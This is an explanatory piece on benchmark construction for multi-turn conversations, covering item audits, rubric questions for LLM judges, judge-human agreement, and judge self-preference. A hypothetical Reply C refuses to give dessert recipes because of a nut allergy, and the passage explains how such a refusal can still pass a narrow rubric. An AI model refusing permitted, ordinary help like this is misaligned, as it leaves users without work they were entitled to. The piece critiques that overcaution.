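The people who checked the *RealCompanion* audit confirmed faults in 34 of 40 flagged items and found none in 50 unflagged ones. The six false alarms show why a model's flags shouldn't trigger automatic corrections. The 50 clean items are encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out faults in as many as 6% of the unflagged items. The auditing model's original instructions also misdescribed the correct answers for one type of item and gave no guidance for another situation, so the builders corrected them and reran the audit.

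A sample can give a misleading error rate if it contains too many doubtful items. Tsang and colleagues audited 100 questions from MOSAIC, their benchmark of conversational memory, and found that only 69% had a correct reference answer. However, they had deliberately included 70 questions that a model had rejected in an earlier trial, and the model had rejected only about 14% of the full set of candidates.

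The reference answer was correct for all 30 questions that had passed the trial but for only 55.7% of the 70 that had failed it. Weighting each group by its share of the released questions, the team estimated that 97.8% of the released reference answers were correct. The 95% confidence interval is 96.3% to 99.4%, or between about 5 and 29 wrong answers among 784 questions.

That estimate fits the published rates only if all 44 questions that annotators restored after a wrongful rejection are counted as correct. This is reasonable, because the annotators had just examined them, but it assumes that they restored none by mistake. New reviewers could test that assumption with little effort.

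*LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussion threads, audited a sample of 100 released items covering every available combination of skill and platform. An adjudicator reread each item from the input that the tested model receives. This is a useful safeguard. An adjudicator who read the MedMT-Bench question this way would have to work out the unnamed symptom from the conversation alone.

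A sample of 100 can distinguish a nearly clean benchmark from a badly flawed one but leaves much uncertainty in between. If the adjudicator finds one faulty item in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the whole benchmark runs from almost zero to about 5%. For a benchmark the size of MultiChallenge, that is between one and about 15 faulty dialogues. Auditing every dialogue would be better for a benchmark this small.

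## Writing the pass-or-fail question for each dialogue

After the last reviewer accepts a dialogue as fair and difficult, the builders still need a way to score replies to it. A program can't score a dessert recipe by comparing it with a reference answer, because thousands of different recipes would be fine. People can judge the replies, but this is slow and expensive because each new model adds another 273. The builders therefore use an LLM judge and give it an instance-level rubric for each dialogue.

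### Why the judge needs a specific question

A simpler method, showing the judge the whole conversation and asking whether the last reply is good, would require the judge to find the anchor by itself. In the nut-allergy dialogue, a judge that misses the allergy will pass a recipe for almond cake because it is clear and complete. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspected that judges would often make this mistake, because the models available as judges failed more than half of the dialogues themselves.

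A human rater writes a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the final reply alone. The rater has already worked out what the history requires. If the user mentioned a nut allergy earlier, for example, the judge only has to check the list of ingredients for nuts.

To test this, the team used GPT-4o and Claude as judges in two conditions and compared their verdicts with those of human raters. In the baseline condition, the judge received the full history and the general pass and fail criteria for that type of dialogue. In the other, it received the final reply and the specific question. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the human ones.

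| Failure type | Final reply, specific question | Full history, general criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned editing | 94.85% | 31.82% |
| Inference memory | 94.62% | 37.53% |
| Self-coherence | 94.12% | 31.05% |
| Instruction retention | 92.26% | 44.44% |
| All dialogues | 93.95% | 37.33% |

The baseline judge's 37.33% is surprisingly low. The raters failed about 77% of the panel's replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. If the 37.33% is the share of matching verdicts, the baseline judge must have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed, which fits the suspicion that judges miss what the tested models miss. The 77% from failing every reply is also a more demanding comparison for the specific questions than the baseline's 37%.

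The specific questions still do well by that standard. The published percentages imply that the automatic judge passed 381 replies and the raters passed 382. At 93.95% agreement, they differed on about 99 of the 1,638 verdicts, so the judge must have passed roughly 50 replies that the raters failed and failed roughly 50 that the raters passed. The second group is about one in eight of the replies the raters passed. Cohen's kappa is about 0.83. Because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out in the totals, the overall scores are more reliable than the verdict on any single reply.

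The experiment removed the judge's access to the conversation history and added a specific question at the same time, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues didn't test a judge that had both. The audio version of the benchmark provides some indirect evidence. Gosai and colleagues give their judge both the history and specific criteria, and it agrees with people about as well (a kappa of 0.87). The specific question therefore probably matters more than hiding the history, although the audio benchmark also used a newer judge and different conversations.

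High agreement doesn't show that a question is well chosen. If the human raters also relied on the written question, a bad one would lead them and the judge to the same wrong verdict. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't specify whether the raters used the questions or judged each reply against the whole conversation. Even if the raters used the whole conversation, they judged only the six panel models, whose failures had shaped the dialogues. A later model may fail in a way the question doesn't cover. Scale AI tightened some of the questions in its 2026 update, so high agreement in the original test had not ruled out problems with them.

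Builders could test the scoring questions more directly by asking people who haven't seen them to read each full dialogue and decide whether each reply meets the user's needs. The builders could then compare those decisions with the answers to the scoring questions, preferably using replies from models outside the panel.

### One question and three replies

In the shorter version of the nut-allergy dialogue, the user asks for dessert recipes that list all their ingredients. The printed scoring question is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" Suppose three models reply as follows.

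- Reply A gives recipes for strawberry panna cotta and baked apples, without nuts.
- Reply B gives the same panna cotta and an orange cake made with almond flour.
- Reply C refuses to give any recipes because of the allergy and suggests asking a bakery.

| Reply | Does any recipe contain nuts? | Verdict if "yes" means pass | Verdict if "no" means pass | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe recipes | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
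| B, almond flour | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C, no recipes | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

MultiChallenge's general rule is that "yes" means a pass, which gives the wrong verdict on A and B. Reversing the rule for this item corrects both verdicts. The judge also has to recognize that almond flour is ground almonds, which current models can do.

Reply C gives the user nothing to cook, but it still passes when "no" means a pass, because a response without recipes can't contain a recipe with nuts. Rewording the question as "Are all the dessert recipes free of nuts?" would make "yes" the right answer for A but wouldn't solve the problem with C. A judge could reasonably answer "yes" because C has no recipes with nuts, or "no" because it has no recipes at all.

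The question should therefore also require the reply to do what the user wanted: "Does this response give at least one dessert recipe with its ingredients, and are all its recipes free of nuts and anything made from nuts?" Now A passes, while B and C fail. One recipe is enough because the dialogue tests memory, and a reply that avoids nuts shouldn't fail for offering too few recipes.

Another difficult case is a reply that includes a walnut topping but tells the user to leave it off the girlfriend's portion. The model has recalled the allergy, but a strict judge would fail the reply because the recipe contains walnuts. Whether the advice is safe enough depends on how the user prepares the food, so the question writer has to decide in advance how to treat such replies.

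Question writers can find many of these problems by inventing a good reply, a wrong reply and a useless reply, then running the judge on all three. In the nut-allergy dialogue, this would have exposed both the reversed answer and the empty pass.

Like a refusal, an incomplete reply can pass a narrow question. In MultiChallenge's workshop example, o1-preview passed with an incomplete schedule because raters checked only the lunch break. The lunch break shows whether the model used the right version of the schedule, but not whether it copied the rest correctly.

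### Test points in medical dialogues

MedMT-Bench (Yang et al.) gives each dialogue one or more test points, which play the same role as MultiChallenge's question. An agent writes them along with the final user message. In one example, a user asks about a "gentle collagen booster" that came up earlier, and the reply must identify it as bakuchiol, a skincare ingredient, not a copper peptide serum. Another dialogue contains three requests in one message, and a reply passes only if it answers all three.

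The judge sees the test points and the final reply. Its instructions are to judge the reply's meaning, not its wording, and to look out for two misleading kinds of answer. One is a reply that claims to refuse but gives the forbidden recommendation anyway, and the other is a vague statement that avoids a direct answer. These warnings help with cases like Reply C, but the test points still have to specify what a useful answer contains.

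Yang and colleagues tried six models as judges, with and without the test points.

| Judge | Agreement without test points | Agreement with test points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.09% | 91.94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.93% | 88.96% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.98% | 87.03% |
| GPT-4o | 39.91% | 86.99% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 39.68% | 86.97% |
| GPT-5 | 40.33% | 85.40% |

All six judges improved by a similar amount, so the improvement doesn't depend on one unusually good judge. The scores without test points are hard to explain, because people passed almost half of the replies on this benchmark, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often than any of the six did. One possible reason is that good replies in these dialogues often look less helpful. For example, a model is right to ask about a contradiction in the patient's story, but a judge that misses the contradiction may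 rate a confident answer higher. Yang and colleagues give no details of the prompt they used without test points, so a poor prompt could also explain part of the gap.

They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main evaluation because it agreed best with people. They also checked whether it favours its own replies and concluded that it doesn't, because its agreement with people was 93% on its own replies and between 89.5% and 94.5% on those of five other models. Agreement rates don't show whether the errors raise or lower a model's score, but the scores also show little sign of favouritism. Gemini scored itself 2.75 points higher than people did, but it also scored GPT-4o 3.25 points higher and GPT-4.1 3 points higher.

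Scoring this way is also cheap because the judge doesn't have to read a long medical conversation for every reply. Yang and colleagues estimate that judging one model's replies to all 400 dialogues costs about $0.72.

Hiding the conversation prevents the judge from detecting when a test point is wrong. In the dialogue about an unnamed symptom after surgery, the printed explanations for the verdicts on Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5 repeat the test point's stomach complaint as if the patient had written it. A judge that could see the conversation might have found the discrepancy.

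### Several criteria, all of which must hold

Gosai and colleagues replaced the single question with a list of criteria. Their 452 spoken conversations have 1,712 criteria in total, an average of almost four each, and a reply passes only if it meets every criterion for its conversation.

In one conversation, the user tells the assistant to respond to every question with one counterargument and one follow-up question. The last message contains two questions, one about video resolution and one about the size of camera sensors. The rubric has four criteria:

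1. a counterargument about video resolution
2. a follow-up question about video resolution
3. a counterargument about sensor size
4. a follow-up question about sensor size.

Qwen 3 Omni met the last three but gave no counterargument about resolution, so it failed. A single question would have produced the same result, but the builders wouldn't have known which part was missing.

Gosai and colleagues therefore report two scores. The pass rate is the share of dialogues in which a reply meets every criterion, and the rubric score is the average share of criteria met per dialogue. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a pass rate of 54.7% and a rubric score of 82.5%. GPT-4o Audio Preview with text output had a pass rate of 25.4% and a rubric score of 67.6%, so it met most of the criteria on average but still failed most of the dialogues.

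Requiring a reply to meet every criterion also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge gets 5% of criteria wrong, independently of each other, a perfect reply to a dialogue with four criteria would fail 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of the time. A reply that misses one criterion would wrongly pass only about 4% of the time, because the judge would have to get that criterion wrong and the other three right. The measured pass rates of good models may therefore be too low.

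The published agreement figures don't show how large this effect is, because they cover individual criteria. Of the six judges, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed most closely with people (kappa 0.87) and DeepSeek V3.1 agreed least (0.77). Gosai and colleagues don't report how often o4-mini and people agreed on whether a whole reply passed. The people also graded the replies using the written criteria, so even perfect agreement would only mean that the judge applied the criteria as people do.

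Some criteria combine several facts, which can make a partly correct reply hard to grade. In a conversation about booking a resort, one criterion requires the reply to mention that check-in is on "Friday 11/14" at a particular resort. GPT-4o Audio Preview gave the right date and resort but not the day of the week, and the printed verdict is a pass. Another grader could reasonably have failed it. Splitting the criterion into separate ones for the date, day and resort would remove the ambiguity, but the builders would then have to decide whether the day matters to the user.

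Some criteria rule out certain content, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". The team added these partly because a long reply can meet many positive criteria just by covering everything. But a blank reply would also meet such a criterion, much as Reply C avoided nuts by giving no recipes. Contributors also had instructions to leave out general requirements that depend only on the final message, and a requirement to provide recipes would probably count as one. Each rubric should therefore include at least one criterion that an empty or evasive reply can't meet.

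### Before or after the failure

In MultiChallenge, writing the question is the last step in producing a dialogue, so the writer can already know how the panel failed. Gosai's contributors also write their criteria after a model has failed. This makes it easy to target a specific mistake, but someone who has spent an hour trying to produce a failure may choose a criterion mainly because the model's reply doesn't meet it. The question may also be too narrow for later models. If all the failing replies suggested food with nuts, the writer has little reason to think about refusals.

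ProactBench avoids the first problem by having its planner write the rubric before the assistant replies. In one dialogue, a user asks what to include in a design review for a street project and mentions that the coordinator is away that week. The rubric rewards a reply that accounts for the possibility that nobody is handling the coordinator's work and for the risk to the schedule. Qwen3.5-397B passed because it suggested listing the known issues and warning the client about possible delays. GPT-5.5 received partial credit because it suggested a coordination log but otherwise mostly returned the checklist the user had requested.

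A rubric written in advance can still be flawed, because the planner may not anticipate every way a reply could help the user. Harfi and colleagues try to reduce this risk by having each rubric describe a principle without prescribing a format. The judge must then interpret more than it would when checking whether a recipe contains nuts.

The team recruited raters through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to test how well people agree with the judge. The raters read the conversation, the reply and the rubric, then chose pass, partial credit or fail. They didn't know which model had written the reply or how the judge had scored it. After excluding one rater, the team had 258 ratings from 17 people.

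Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters and can treat a disagreement between pass and fail as more serious than one between pass and partial credit. A value of 0.69 means that the raters agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but still disagreed fairly often.

Of the 60 replies in the sample, 45 had at least three ratings. The majority verdict matched the judge's on 29, or 64%. The two verdicts were one step apart on another 13, and on the remaining three, people passed a reply that the judge had failed. People were more lenient than the judge on 11 replies and stricter on five. Harfi and colleagues consider this balanced, and with only 16 disagreements the difference could be due to chance. But people gave 25 full passes and the judge only 18, so the published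 pass rates may be slightly low.

The 64% isn't directly comparable with MultiChallenge's 94%. ProactBench has three possible verdicts, and the sample contained similar numbers of each, so a judge couldn't do well by choosing the most common one. If partial credit counts as a failure, agreement rises to 71% (32 of 45). That is still much lower than 94%, probably because deciding whether a suggestion is useful enough takes more judgement than checking a list of ingredients.

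The rule for excluding raters was somewhat circular because it depended on agreement with the judge, which the study was also measuring. The team had decided in advance to remove anyone whose agreement was close to chance. Removing the one rater who met this criterion raised the weighted kappa for individual ratings only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50.

Because the raters saw the rubrics, this study doesn't test whether the rubrics reward the right behaviour. In another study that comes closer, Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric and had it write new replies for the point when the user has finished the main task. People preferred these to the model's original replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. This suggests that the rubrics describe something people value. But the answer options used the phrase "more helpful and proactive", which may have encouraged people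 to choose the reply with more unrequested advice.

### When another judge changes the ranking

A judge can agree reasonably well with people and still favour certain models. When ProactBench replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge on 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5's lead after task completion shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

Even the model with the highest overall score changed under the new judges. The table includes the model that won under both new judges and the three models from the judges' own families.

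| Tested model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 63.3% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3% | 56.8% | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each received its highest score from the judge in its own family. Harfi and colleagues found no systematic bias across all the disagreements, and the confidence intervals for these scores overlap, but the pattern is still a good reason not to rely on a single judge when the leading models have close scores. Builders could use several judges from different companies, or exclude the tested models as judges, as Gosai and colleagues did.

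A more specific rubric should also leave a judge less room to favour a familiar writing style, because it only has to decide something like whether a recipe contains nuts. When GPT-4o judged its own replies on MultiChallenge, it passed 30 of them, and human raters passed 29.

### Dialogues that the judge can't score

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues admit that holding back dialogues whose question is too hard for an LLM judge limits the benchmark's difficulty. They don't report how many they held back.

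The limit applies to how hard a reply is to check, which can be very different from how hard it is to write. Many models struggle to remember a nut allergy after several unrelated messages but can easily find almonds in a recipe. The benchmark can therefore include many dialogues that the judge itself would fail.

The excluded dialogues are probably those that are also hard to check. Suppose a user revises a 30-entry budget several times, then asks for the second version with only the travel costs changed. The judge would have to compare every entry with the correct version. The builders could split this into 30 simple criteria, but if the judge had a 1% chance of misjudging each one, a perfect reply would fail about 26% of the time. An ordinary program would be more reliable if it could extract the numbers from the reply.

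Other dialogues may not have a simple test. A user might spend several messages explaining a difficult relationship with a late uncle, then ask for a condolence letter to his widow. A question about whether the letter mentions a certain argument would be easy to score, but a letter can avoid the argument and still be hurtful. People would have to judge such replies until an LLM judge could match their verdicts. Builders can hold these dialogues back, test each new judge on them, and release the ones where its verdicts match people's.
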